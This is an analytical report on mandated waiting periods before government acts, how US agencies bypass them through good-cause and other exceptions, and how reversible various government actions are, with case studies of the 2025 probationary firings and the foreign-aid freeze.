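The EU's procurement standstill is the clearest example of a delay that lawmakers designed to give courts time to act. In 1996, an Austrian ministry chose a supplier for a motorway data system and signed the contract the same day. The losing bidders learned of it from the press. Under Austrian law, the award and the contract were made at the same time, so there was no separate decision for a reviewer to annul. In *Alcatel Austria* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that member states must let bidders challenge an award before the contract is signed, while the award can still be annulled.

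Directive 2007/66/EC turned this into a fixed delay for larger public contracts. After choosing a winner, the authority sends the other bidders its decision with a summary of the reasons. It must then wait at least 10 days before signing if it sent the decision electronically. If it used the post, it must wait at least 15 days from sending or 10 from receipt. Each period starts the day after the decision is sent or received. Countries can exempt some contracts, including those with only one bidder.

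If a bidder asks for review during the standstill, the authority cannot sign until the review body has ruled, at least on whether to keep the contract on hold. This automatic extension prevents the wait from ending just before a ruling, but only if someone files in time. The US delays have no such extension, so the agency can go ahead after 30 or 60 days unless a judge has already intervened.

The sanction is also stronger. A court can declare a contract ineffective if the authority signed too early, deprived a bidder of the chance to challenge the award, and broke another procurement rule in a way that hurt the bidder's chances of winning. For early signature alone, a country may instead provide for a fine or a shorter contract. Courts can also uphold a contract for overriding reasons of public interest.

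The European Commission reviewed these rules in 2017 and concluded that they generally met their objectives, but it could not quantify their costs and benefits. It reviewed the remedies as a whole and did not separately estimate what the ten days achieve. The standstill has a great advantage that most automated acts lack, because it protects companies that already know about the tender, have money at stake and can afford lawyers.

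### Which acts have a delay

| Act | Delay | What starts the clock | Sanction for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US federal rule | 30 days | Publication of the rule | A court may set the rule aside or postpone it |
| Major US federal rule | 60 days | Report to Congress or publication, whichever is later | Courts rarely enforce the duty to report |
| Reduction in force | 60 days, or as few as 30 with the president's approval | Written notice to the employee | The Merit Systems Protection Board can invalidate the layoff |
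| Removal of tenured federal staff | 30 days | Written notice of the proposed removal | Appeal to the same board |
| Dismissal for poor work during probation | None | None | Very limited appeal rights |
| Cutting a benefit after a computer match | The program's own response period, otherwise 30 days | Notice of the findings | The data supply must stop; damages if the breach was wilful |
| Signing a larger public contract in the EU | 10 or 15 days | Sending the award decision to bidders | A court may declare the contract ineffective, or impose a fine or a shorter term |

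None of these delays applies when a US agency terminates a foreign student's record, issues a fine, cancels a company's contract, freezes a grant, locks an account, deletes a file or publishes confidential data. Other laws protect people against some of these acts. For example, constitutional due process often requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away a benefit, but it sets no fixed number of days.

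The length of a delay also has little to do with how hard the act is to undo. A tenured civil servant gets 30 days' notice of a removal that the government could later reverse with back pay, while the table lists no delay for releasing a confidential file, which no one can take back.

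## How governments bypass mandated delay

Most of these delays have exceptions, because governments sometimes have to act sooner. The attorney general's 1947 manual on the Administrative Procedure Act gave the example of an aviation regulator that learns from an accident investigation that a safety rule must change at once. But the agency usually decides for itself whether an exception applies, and it may have achieved its aim by the time a court disagrees.

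The exceptions for new rules matter to automated action because software can apply a changed rule to everyone at once.

### The good cause exception

Before issuing a substantive rule, a US agency must normally publish a proposal, invite the public to comment and respond to the main points. This "notice and comment" usually takes months, so it delays a rule for much longer than the 30-day wait that follows publication. The good cause exception has a separate clause for each stage. Section 553(b)(B) of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment on three grounds:

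- Notice and comment would be impracticable, meaning that the agency could not do its job in time.
- They would be unnecessary, because the change is trivial or the agency has no choice about it.
- They would be contrary to the public interest, usually because delay would do harm. Sometimes the warning itself would do the harm. In the 1970s a court accepted that announcing a price freeze in advance could set off a rush to raise prices.

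Under section 553(b)(B) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can skip notice and comment if it finds good cause to consider them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Section 553(d)(3) also lets an agency skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect for good cause, but it doesn't list any grounds. In both cases, the agency must publish its finding with the rule. The three grounds in section 553(b)(B) also excuse a major rule from the 60-day wait under the Congressional Review Act.

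Courts read the good cause exception to notice and comment narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). They want evidence of a specific harm, and they generally reject claims of an emergency that the agency created or worsened by its own delay. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the health department issue an emergency rule ahead of an expected surge in COVID-19 cases, and did not hold the two months spent preparing the rule against the department. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had skipped notice and comment to relieve a company of the cost of complying with a regulation. The court pointed out that almost any regulation imposes hardship on someone, so agencies would always have good cause if such hardship were enough.

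The clause on the 30-day wait is easier to satisfy in some courts, which weigh only the need for speed against fairness to people who need time to prepare. Many courts, however, treat the two clauses alike. At least one court has also required challengers to show that the early start harmed them within those 30 days.

An agency planning an automated sweep for benefit fraud would probably argue that a warning would let the guilty hide their money. Courts have been wary of similar arguments. A federal appeals court twice rejected the claim that advance notice of stricter asylum procedures would cause a surge at the border, because the government had too little evidence and most new rules lead some people to act before they take effect.

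### How often agencies skip the wait

The best-known figures are old. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) covers 2003 to 2010, and later counts used different definitions.

| Period | Rules counted | Issued without advance notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2010 | 568 major rules | About 35% |
| 2003–2010 | About 30,000 other rules | About 44% |
| January 2013–January 2025 | 1,177 major rules | 11%, counting only interim and direct final rules |
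| January 20–July 31, 2025 | All final rules | About 31% |

The 11% figure in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers only interim final and direct final rules. An interim final rule takes effect at once and the agency takes comments afterwards, while a direct final rule takes effect later unless someone objects. Because GAO left out other rules that skipped notice, the drop from 35% to 11% does not show that agencies skipped notice less often. Of the 116 interim final rules in the newer study, 82 cited good cause.

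*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) reports the 31% figure, which comes from a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. It is no higher than the older figures, so the counts alone do not show that the second Trump administration skips notice unusually often. Hart-Curran and Kranz object mainly to the reasons the administration gives for skipping notice.

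Agencies also break the 60-day waiting period without claiming any exception. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) covers the 462 major rules of the Biden years. In 70 of them, the agency claimed good cause for a shorter wait. In another 119, the agency set too early an effective date, and 43 of these allowed less than 30 days. Some reached Congress after their planned effective dates.

Much of this looks like poor administration. Both houses of Congress insist on paper copies, and agencies were unsure when a copy counted as received. The health department sometimes counted the 60 days from the day a draft went on public display, which is always too early. But EPA missed the deadline for only one of its 35 major rules, so compliance was possible. Other agencies had little reason to try as hard, since courts rarely enforce the Act.

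### The April 2025 memorandum

On April 9, 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal unlawful regulations without notice and comment. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* listed ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to test their rules against. The legal argument was that keeping a plainly unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires repeal.

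The weak point in repealing unlawful rules without public comment is who decides that they are unlawful. The Regulatory Review's *Public Engagement in Expedited Agency Rulemaking* objects that no court had rejected the rules Trump wanted to repeal. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held in 1982 that the public should have a say in whether a regulation is defective. In 2020 it let the Interior Department withdraw rules without comment, but the court itself had already found those rules defective.

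Few agencies have relied on the memorandum's theory, so courts have had little chance to rule on it. The Energy Department came close to relying on it in April 2025, when it repealed a limit on the water flow of shower heads. It acted within a week of a presidential order and cited that order as its only reason. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost all shower heads on sale already met the limit.

Judges have been sceptical of similar shortcuts. In December 2025 a court in Massachusetts struck down a halt to federal approvals for wind energy, holding that the president's instruction did not sufficiently explain the agencies' decision. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that in June another Massachusetts judge struck down a $100,000 fee on visa applications for skilled workers, partly for lack of notice and comment. Another court had earlier upheld the fee.

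Democratic administrations also use these methods to bypass delay. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled in August against a Biden administration direct final rule on cooking appliances, and accused the administration of trying to dodge a public controversy over gas stoves.

### Winning by replacing the rule

An agency can benefit from claiming good cause even if the claim would have failed in court. In July 2025, EPA issued two interim rules that postponed pollution deadlines, one for oil and gas sites and one for iron and steel plants. Environmental groups challenged both rules within weeks. Meanwhile, EPA took comments and issued final versions in December.

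The D.C. Circuit then dismissed the challenge to the oil and gas rule as moot, and in July 2026 it did the same in the iron and steel case. The judges wrote that they "could provide no meaningful relief" even if EPA had lacked good cause, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). The companies benefited from the interim rules for four to five months, and no court decided whether EPA had been entitled to issue them.

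A 2020 Supreme Court decision, *Little Sisters of the Poor*, makes it legally safer for agencies to issue an interim rule first and take comments afterward. The Court treated those later comments as roughly equivalent to comments taken before the rule, so the final version is hard to challenge on the ground that the agency skipped the earlier step. That may be reasonable for a rule whose effects an agency can reverse. But if software had used the interim rule to close accounts or delete records, later comments would not restore them.

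### Foreign affairs, security and emergencies

Rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function of the United States are exempt from notice and comment and from the 30-day wait. Agencies rarely claimed this exemption in the past. It appears in only three of the 116 interim rules that GAO reviewed.

In February 2026 the Justice Department used it, along with an exemption for internal procedure, to change how the Board of Immigration Appeals handles cases. Under the new rule, many people facing deportation would have lost their appeals by default. A court in Washington struck down those parts of the rule, reasoning that the government's reading would exempt almost any immigration regulation. The government appealed.

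The exemption for grants, benefits and contracts covers more of what agencies might automate. Since 1971 the health department had promised not to use it to avoid notice and comment. It withdrew the promise in March 2025, saying the extra procedure was costly and made it harder to adapt quickly. The department did not need a court's approval because the promise had been voluntary.

Governments can sometimes avoid a mandated delay by using another statute. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from certain pollution standards for two years if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires it. In July 2025, EPA postponed the standards for coke ovens by interim rule, then reversed itself because it no longer believed the plants faced significant immediate problems. In November, Trump exempted all the coke oven plants under the Clean Air Act provision. The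 administration argues that courts essentially cannot review that decision, and the exemptions stayed in force while the case continued.

An emergency declaration can support a claim of good cause for skipping notice and comment, but it does not suspend the requirement by itself. The health department relied on such a declaration in April 2020 when it relaxed Medicare and Medicaid rules for the pandemic. Congress can also authorise faster action directly, as it did for the pandemic loans to small businesses.

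The exception for layoffs is narrower. The president can at most halve the notice period, whereas good cause can reduce a wait to nothing.

### The pocket rescission

In August 2025 the Trump administration used a waiting period against Congress, although the period was meant to protect Congress. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. A president can ask Congress to cancel the funds and can withhold them for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree in that time, the president must release the money.

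At the end of August, Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Most of the money would expire on September 30, before the end of the 45 days Congress has to consider such a request. Congress can normally defeat a request by doing nothing, but this time the money would lapse unless Congress acted. GAO had already concluded that this manoeuvre, called a pocket rescission, was illegal.

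A federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but on September 26 the Supreme Court put the order on hold for about $4 billion of it. In a preliminary ruling, the majority thought the government had made a sufficient case that the Act barred the aid groups' lawsuit. The fiscal year ended four days later. A longer waiting period would have made the tactic easier, because the government benefited from delay.

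### How automation strains the exceptions

Justifying an exception to a required delay takes effort, and agencies often do it badly. In six of the major rules from the Biden years, the agency tried to claim good cause but left out the finding that the law requires. A language model would be unlikely to omit that finding. It could also write a different, plausible justification for each of 140,000 stopped payments, for instance under the Computer Matching Act's exception for public health or safety. Judges who can test the evidence behind one rule could not do so for thousands of separate findings.

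AI also weakens some excuses for haste. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit accepted a claim of good cause partly because three full-time employees had to write complicated rules by a tight deadline. An agency whose software can draft rules and sort comments would find that argument harder to make.

Real emergencies may also become more common. Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers were tolerable because wars and crises ended, and fears that AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make the threat permanent. In one imagined case, the crisis passes in 48 hours but the government never switches off the surveillance it set up in response. The president's AI systems might also judge what counts as an emergency. The United States already had more than 40 continuing national emergencies when Rozenshtein spoke in October 2025.

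The pandemic is a partly reassuring precedent because agencies mostly stopped expediting major rules on COVID-19 well before the public health emergency ended in May 2023. GAO dates 54 of the 55 expedited rules to 2020 and 2021. Cyberattacks, however, might not subside as the pandemic did.

### What keeps an exception narrow

Lawmakers can list the events that trigger an exception. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on procedure, concluded in 1983 that nobody could list every case of good cause in advance, but it did identify some recurring ones, such as imminent harm to people or property. The coke-oven exemptions also had named triggers, but these did little to limit their use because the president decided whether they applied. The Congressional Review Act's exception for hunting, fishing and camping rules is much harder to stretch, since anyone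 can see whether a rule is about fishing. For automated acts, a trigger such as "a confirmed intrusion into this payment system" would be safer than "national security".

Written reasons are useful when they contain facts that an outsider can check. EPA had stated that coke ovens faced no significant immediate problems, which challengers could cite against the later exemption. The reason given for the shower-head repeal, that the president had ordered it, included no such facts. Because AI can easily produce fluent explanations, requiring agencies to attach the underlying evidence would be more useful than requiring them to explain their decisions.

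Automatic expiry would stop temporary measures from becoming permanent by neglect. One analysis found that agencies never replaced 69% of interim rules under Obama and 82% in Trump's first term. A bill in the previous Congress would have ended most such rules after 180 days unless the agency began the ordinary rulemaking process. The bill would not have affected EPA's two interim rules, which the agency replaced after 125 and 153 days. To prevent a pocket rescission, the president's power to withhold money would have to expire while there was still time to spend it.

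Rozenshtein suggests limiting emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them, but acknowledges that a president could veto such a law.

Later review does little good if the agency can end the case by replacing the rule. Congress could let courts decide, even after a rule is replaced, whether the original claim of good cause was valid, and order a remedy for what happened in between. In the EPA cases, the remedy might have required companies to account for the extra months of pollution. For a stopped payment, it could be back payment with interest.

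## Which government actions can be undone

Back payment with interest makes up for a stopped payment only if money can repair the loss. That depends on what the agency did and on what happened before anyone tried to reverse it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) illustrates this with a software agent that shops online. Every step costs one unit, except returning a shipped item, which costs ten. Once the agent has placed an order, getting the item back in its cart costs at least three units if the item has not shipped and at least twelve if it has. The cost has no upper limit, because the item may sell out before the agent can put it back in the cart, and the agent then has to search again, perhaps many times.

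Government actions vary in how much they cost to undo and how certain the reversal is. An agency that can recall a payment only while the money is still in the account may get it back at little cost, but it has no guarantee.

### Money sent by mistake

The US government is the largest user of the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries ordinary transfers between American banks. With some exceptions, agencies follow the rules of Nacha, the association that governs the network.

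Under Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, a reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original payment settles. The sender may reverse a payment only for a few errors, mainly a duplicate payment, the wrong recipient, the wrong amount or the wrong date. Discovering later that the recipient was not entitled to the money is not a permitted reason. If the sender reverses a payment for any other reason, the recipient's bank can reject the reversal, and it has about 60 days to do so when a consumer complains.

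Even a proper reversal can arrive after the recipient has withdrawn the money. The sender must make a reasonable attempt to warn the recipient, but Treasury found that its own attempts often failed and proposed to drop the requirement. It kept the requirement after industry groups objected, according to the Federal Register (2017). Five days may be enough to catch a batch that a program sent twice, but they are of little use when a program gets eligibility wrong, because those errors look like ordinary payments until somebody audits them.

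A slower procedure called reclamation recovers federal benefits paid after the recipient has died or become legally incapacitated. It does not cover salaries, tax refunds or payments to contractors. U.S. Treasury's *Reclamations* sets out the steps after a death:

1. The agency has 120 days from learning of the death to start the process. The government then sends the bank a notice.
2. The bank has up to one business day to check the balance and, if its contract with the customer allows, to block further withdrawals.
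3. Within 60 days, the bank returns what is left and names whoever withdrew the rest.
4. The agency tries to collect from those people.
5. If it fails, the bank covers the shortfall, but only up to the value of the payments that arrived within 45 days of the death. A bank that knew of the death or replied late can owe the full amount.

In one of Treasury's examples, four payments of $200 arrive after the recipient's death. The account still holds $300, the agency collects $250 from the people who withdrew the rest, and the bank pays $200. The government never recovers the last $50.

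The procedure is elaborate because money belongs to the account holder once the bank has credited it, and the government cannot simply order the bank to take it back. Someone whom the government has wrongly recorded as dead can stop a reclamation by proving to the bank that they are alive, but they must contact the agency and enrol again to restart their monthly benefit.

The government can also treat an overpayment as a debt and deduct it from later payments, such as tax refunds, wages or Social Security. The agency must first establish that the debt is valid and tell the person in writing of their right to see and dispute the records. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Offset Program*, these deductions recovered more than $3.8 billion in fiscal year 2024, though this includes unpaid child support and debts to states. The government can recover money this way only from people who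 are still due government payments.

Faster payment systems remove the chance to reverse a payment quickly. The U.S. Treasury now lets agencies pay people through FedNow, a Federal Reserve service that moves money within seconds at any hour. The Federal Reserve has acknowledged that instant payments are irrevocable, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud*. An agency that pays the wrong person this way has to ask for the money back or collect it as a debt.

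### Money stopped by mistake

An agency that wrongly stops a payment can easily send the money later, but that does not return a flat to a tenant who lost it over unpaid rent in the meantime. Researchers can measure such losses unusually precisely for the 2025 foreign-aid freeze, because clinics record how many patients they treat.

The freeze affected PEPFAR, the US programme that supported HIV services in 55 countries. On January 24, the government ordered work to stop. On February 11, a restraining order let programmes funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) resume, so their formal stoppage lasted 19 days. Saito, Farahani and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention*, followed 165 CDC-funded clinics until the end of March.

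| Average HIV tests per week | Before the stoppage | During it | After work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 2,476 | 2,205 | 2,519 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1,511 | 1,424 | 1,019 |
| South Sudan | 3,542 | 3,811 | 3,483 |
| Zambia | 3,360 | 2,345 | 2,195 |

Testing recovered in Angola and never fell in South Sudan, where clinics had stockpiled supplies in case of election unrest. In Congo and Zambia, it remained about a third below its earlier level. Factors other than the restraining order also affected these figures. Rebels had seized parts of eastern Congo, which led to lockdowns. Clinics in Congo and Zambia had also relied on referrals from programmes that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded, and most of those programmes stayed cancelled.

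To reopen, a clinic needs working support services as well as permission. In Zambia, PEPFAR had paid for four-fifths of the courier system that took blood samples to laboratories. In *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia*, Saito and colleagues describe how the system collapsed when the organisations that paid for fuel, couriers and laboratory staff withdrew. The US government had issued a waiver for life-saving services, but it did not bring these organisations back. The paper also cites a survey in which aid organisations feared spending money that the government might never reimburse.

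Later studies found lasting damage on a larger scale. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 31,628 sites. The number of people receiving HIV treatment fell by only 1% in a year, but clinics carried out 14.7 million fewer tests, a drop of 18%, and had 62,541 fewer health workers delivering services, a drop of 24%. The initial freeze accounts for only part of the decline, because these figures reflect a whole year of cancellations, including the closure of USAID, and some sites reported irregularly.

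*Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% of the clinics and programmes that responded to a mid-2025 survey had experienced disruption to HIV services. Only 14% of those had fully resolved it. *Old threats anew* reports that organisations that answered another survey had closed at least 1,714 sites after the government ended or delayed their payments. That is probably an undercount, since only 166 of the 708 organisations approached took part (Sherwood, Lankiewicz and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring PEPFAR Disruptions at Scale*).

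A clinic can offer a missed test later, but a woman who learns of her infection months late may already have passed the virus to her baby, and a late payment cannot undo that transmission.

### Staff

An administrator can change a dismissed employee's record back to "active" in a minute, but getting the employee back to work takes longer. The agency has to restore their pay and accounts, renew their security clearance if it has lapsed, and find them a desk, which is hard if the agency has given up the lease on the building. The employee must also want to return, and even someone with a legal right to reinstatement may have moved to another city for a new job.

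The HIV programmes show how much a service's recovery depends on getting its staff back. Saito and colleagues attribute the recovery of HIV testing in Angola to quickly remobilising staff. In Zambia, the government told its own health workers to take on the extra HIV work, but there were too few of them to replace the people who had gone.

### Data

Software can harm people by altering, deleting, copying or disclosing their records. If the agency still has a backup from before the error, it can reverse an alteration or deletion, but not copying or disclosure. An operator finds the last correct version, restores it and re-enters any valid changes made since. This won't work if the agency keeps backups for 90 days and discovers the error after 100. Restoring a record also doesn't cancel decisions that others made while it was wrong. For example, an employer who dismissed a foreign student because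 a database showed no legal status may have hired someone else.

A backup doesn't help when someone copies data, because the original is still intact. To undo the copying, someone has to find and delete every copy, then show that no others exist. Disclosing data can't be undone, even immediately afterward.

A dispute at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, illustrates the difficulty. In early 2025, OPM gave DOGE staff access to systems holding records on tens of millions of past, present and prospective federal workers. Workers and their unions sued that February and asked for a restraining order. The government asked the court to treat this as a request for a preliminary injunction, and the plaintiffs agreed, according to an opinion published by FindLaw. The court granted the injunction in June.

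OPM then argued that the case was moot. Only five DOGE agents still worked there and none had access to the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. In December 2025, Judge Denise Cote found no support in the record for the claim that the effects had been "eradicated" (Eslinger, 2025, *OPM Must Face DOGE Data Access Suit*).

On October 20, 2026, Cote ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully and had given no credible reason for sharing the records. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that the court had not yet decided on a remedy and that the workers wanted it to order the deletion of any extracted data. OPM could withdraw access by changing a setting. But if anyone copied the data, a deletion order would work only if the government knew where the copies were,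 and the order would come more than 20 months after the lawsuit began.

### Fines, licences and detention

Agencies can compensate people for most financial penalties. They can refund a fine, as Michigan did after the false MiDAS accusations. But one penalty can lead to others, such as the refusal of Patti Jo Cahoo's later claim. Mistakes in Treasury's offset system are also hard for the affected person to correct. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions for Debtors in the Treasury Offset Program*, its staff cannot refund money taken for a mistaken debt, so the person has to persuade the agency that reported the debt.

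An agency can restore a suspended licence and, if the law allows, pay for lost earnings. But a restaurant that closed for three months may have lost its cooks and regular customers. Public accusations are also hard to undo, because a correction rarely reaches everyone who heard the original claim.

Detention is irreversible under the definitions used here. A court can award money for a month in a cell, but it cannot give back the time or what the detainee missed, such as the birth of a child. Removal from the country can also be irreversible, because a US court has no direct power over a foreign government that now holds the person.

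### Time, volume and other people

The same act can move from one class to another within weeks. If an agency stops a benefit by mistake and corrects the error the same day, before the payment was due, the recipient loses nothing. If it takes a month to correct the error, the agency owes back payment and perhaps late fees. Once the landlord has evicted the recipient, the loss may be irreversible. The deadline for a bank reversal is known in advance, but an agency usually cannot see when someone's savings will run out. A rule that labels "stopping a payment" as reversible would therefore be correct only if the agency fixed its mistakes soon enough.

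The chance of being able to rehire an entire dismissed team falls with the team's size as well as with time. Suppose each dismissed employee has a 10% chance every month of taking another job for good. After *t* months, the chance that one person is still available is 0.9^*t*. For a team of *n* people whose decisions are independent, the chance that all of them are still available is 0.9^(*n* × *t*).

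| Months since dismissal | One employee still available | All five members of a team still available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 59% |
| 3 | 73% | 21% |
| 6 | 53% | 4% |

The 10% is only an illustration, and real decisions are not independent, since one colleague's departure may encourage others to leave. A team can also cope without one member, unless only that person understood an essential system, such as the payment system. But the calculation shows why an agency might be able to reverse any single dismissal but not all of them. If it has also dismissed its payroll and personnel staff, nobody is left to process the reinstatements. A court could order back pay for every former USAID employee, but that would not restore the agency.

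Simple corrections also take a lot of work when there are many of them. If a clerk needs half an hour to investigate and restart a wrongly stopped payment, correcting 140,000 of them would take 70,000 hours, or about a year's work for 35 people. Software could restart all the stopped payments at once, but that would include any the agency had been right to stop.

Finally, other people come to rely on what the government has done. A new tenant may have leased the office an agency gave up, and someone else may have taken a dismissed employee's job. After the aid freeze, many governments reassigned health workers to keep HIV services running, according to Honermann and colleagues. Sending them back could disrupt the clinics that now depend on them. The reclamation rules are meant to divide such losses fairly by limiting what a bank owes if it did not know of the death.

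Automation can lead one agency to rely on another's records sooner. Treasury's system automatically checks federal payments against its list of debts, so another agency's mistake about a debt can reduce someone's tax refund without anyone making a further decision.

| Act | Class | Reversal window | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a bank transfer twice or to the wrong person | Restorable while the money is in the account | Five banking days after settlement | Any money the recipient has already withdrawn |
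| Paying a benefit after a death | Compensable | Agency must start within 120 days of learning of the death; payments over six years old are usually out of reach | Losses for the agency, the bank or the people who withdrew the money |
| Sending an instant payment to the wrong person | Compensable | None through the payment system | A debt that the agency must collect |
| Stopping a payment | Restorable at first, then compensable, eventually irreversible | Until the recipient can no longer cover essential costs | Eviction, a closed clinic, missed treatment |
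| Dismissing one employee | Compensable | Until the person no longer wants to return | Months without pay, an interrupted career |
| Dismissing a whole team or agency | Irreversible once enough people have left | Shrinks with every departure | Lost knowledge and services |
| Altering or deleting a record | Restorable | As long as a good backup exists | Decisions that others based on the error |
| Copying records | Restorable only if someone can find every copy | Until copies spread beyond the agency's knowledge | Doubt about whether other copies exist |
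| Disclosing confidential data | Irreversible | None | Readers' knowledge of the contents |
| Imposing a fine | Mostly compensable | As long as the law allows a refund | Further penalties, damaged reputation |
| Suspending a licence | Mostly compensable | Until the business fails | Lost customers and staff |
| Detaining a person | Irreversible | None for time already served | Lost time, damaged reputation |

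## Reinstatement, back pay and restitution after the fact

Acting too fast would matter much less if governments reliably repaired their mistakes later. Dismissals and wrongly collected debts ought to be among the easier mistakes to repair, since money can offset much of the loss. The United States, Australia and the Netherlands have each had to attempt such repairs for tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

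### Who can get money from the US government

The Back Pay Act covers federal employees who lose pay through an unjustified personnel action, such as an unlawful dismissal. The agency owes them what they would normally have earned, minus what they earned from other work in the meantime, plus interest. An employee paid $5,000 a month who is out of the job for eight months and earns $15,000 elsewhere would get $25,000 before interest. The Act can also cover legal fees, but it pays nothing for distress or a lost home.

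A body with legal authority must first find that the action was unjustified. For most tenured staff, that body is the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can also order the agency to reinstate the employee. In early 2025, probationary staff could appeal a dismissal for poor performance only on the grounds of certain kinds of discrimination or procedural errors, but they could challenge a reduction in force as tenured staff could.

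People outside the civil service have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government unless Congress consents. In the Administrative Procedure Act, Congress consented only to suits for "relief other than money damages". A district judge can therefore set aside an unlawful act but usually can't award money for the harm it did. The Court of Federal Claims hears most contract claims for more than $10,000, as well as claims under laws that require the government to pay. It can award money but has little power to stop a policy.

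In August 2025, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court applied this division to medical research grants that the government had cancelled. It left in place a lower court's ruling against the policy behind the cancellations, but suspended the part that restored the grants, reasoning that claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Another law stops that court from hearing a claim while the same plaintiff has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. A laboratory might therefore have to challenge the policy first and sue for its money later, by which time its researchers may have left.

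### The 2025 probationary firings

In early 2025, federal agencies fired 25,406 probationary employees in less than a month. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) reconstructs how this happened. On January 20, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies to list all their probationary staff within four days. It later required updates as often as daily and set a February 17 deadline for dismissing everyone their agency had not identified as "mission-critical".

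Agencies that wanted to keep probationary employees had to ask OPM. The National Transportation Safety Board had 20, and 19 of them were working on two recent air crashes and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. Its chair decided to keep all 20 but had to write again before an OPM adviser replied that it was "fine to exempt them".

OPM also supplied a template letter with blanks for the employee's name and job. The letter attributed the dismissal to performance, which agencies had generally not assessed. An inspector general found that only 43 of the 7,300 probationary employees fired by the Internal Revenue Service had a rating below "fully successful", according to Nextgov's *The Trump administration is considering notifying probationary employees they were fired* (2025). More than half had never had a review. Hours before the letters went out, a manager at the Interior Department told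 staff that the notices would make clear that performance was not the reason.

The false reason made the firings harder to repair. It came up in the fired employees' job interviews, and it deprived them of the notice and fuller appeal rights that come with a reduction in force.

Unions and nonprofit groups sued on February 19. On March 13, Alsup ordered six agencies to reinstate their probationary staff. According to the Economic Policy Institute, Judge James Bredar in Maryland ordered reinstatements at 18 agencies in a case brought by 19 states and the District of Columbia. The Merit Systems Protection Board had already ordered the Agriculture Department to temporarily reinstate about 6,000 workers.

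Higher courts soon suspended both judges' orders. The Supreme Court paused Alsup's in April on a technical ground, without deciding whether the firings were lawful. Agencies could then fire everyone again, but most didn't. The departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Housing and Urban Development were among those that did, according to Defense One (2025).

Danny Rosenthal and Charlotte Schwartz, lawyers who represent some of the workers, estimate that the lawsuits saved about 17,000 jobs. Their figure, on the same blog as Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update*, is the difference between the about 24,000 people who received termination notices and the fewer than 7,000 who finally lost their jobs. They attribute every surviving job to the lawsuits, though some agencies might have changed their minds anyway. They themselves think the policy was fragile because OPM developed it hastily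 and it had little political support.

Still, this was a large and fairly quick repair. Alsup's reinstatement order came 27 days after February 14, when the mass firings began at several departments. The jobs still existed and most people had not yet moved on. The timing suggests that with a 30-day waiting period, employees given notice on February 14 would still have been working when the judge ruled, and nobody would have needed to rehire them.

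### Winning without getting the job back

Judge Alsup gave a final ruling on September 12, seven months after the firings. He held that the terminations were unlawful because OPM had no authority to order other agencies to dismiss their staff. Normally he would have reinstated the workers, but he expected the Supreme Court to overrule such an order and wrote that "too much water has now passed under the bridge". Many of the workers had found other jobs, and reorganisations had abolished many of the posts.

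Alsup instead told the agencies to correct their personnel files and send each person a letter stating that the dismissal was not based on their performance. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Evaded Order to Correct Fired Workers’ Record, Judge Says* (2025) reports that in August, Alsup had already accused agencies of refusing to send the letters that an earlier order required. The September ruling set a deadline of November 14 and required sworn proof of compliance.

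When an agency had rehired someone under a court order and then dismissed them again, the ruling also barred it from backdating the second dismissal to the date of the first. Backdating would have erased the weeks in between, which can determine whether someone has completed probation. About 50 Commerce Department employees had completed theirs between their first dismissal on February 27 and their second on April 10. Their lawyers argued that they had therefore gained the protections of tenured staff, and the department soon offered them their jobs back.

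The government's appeal was still pending in August 2026, 18 months after the firings. That month, the government told the Ninth Circuit appeals court that the district court had lacked jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck" (Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*).

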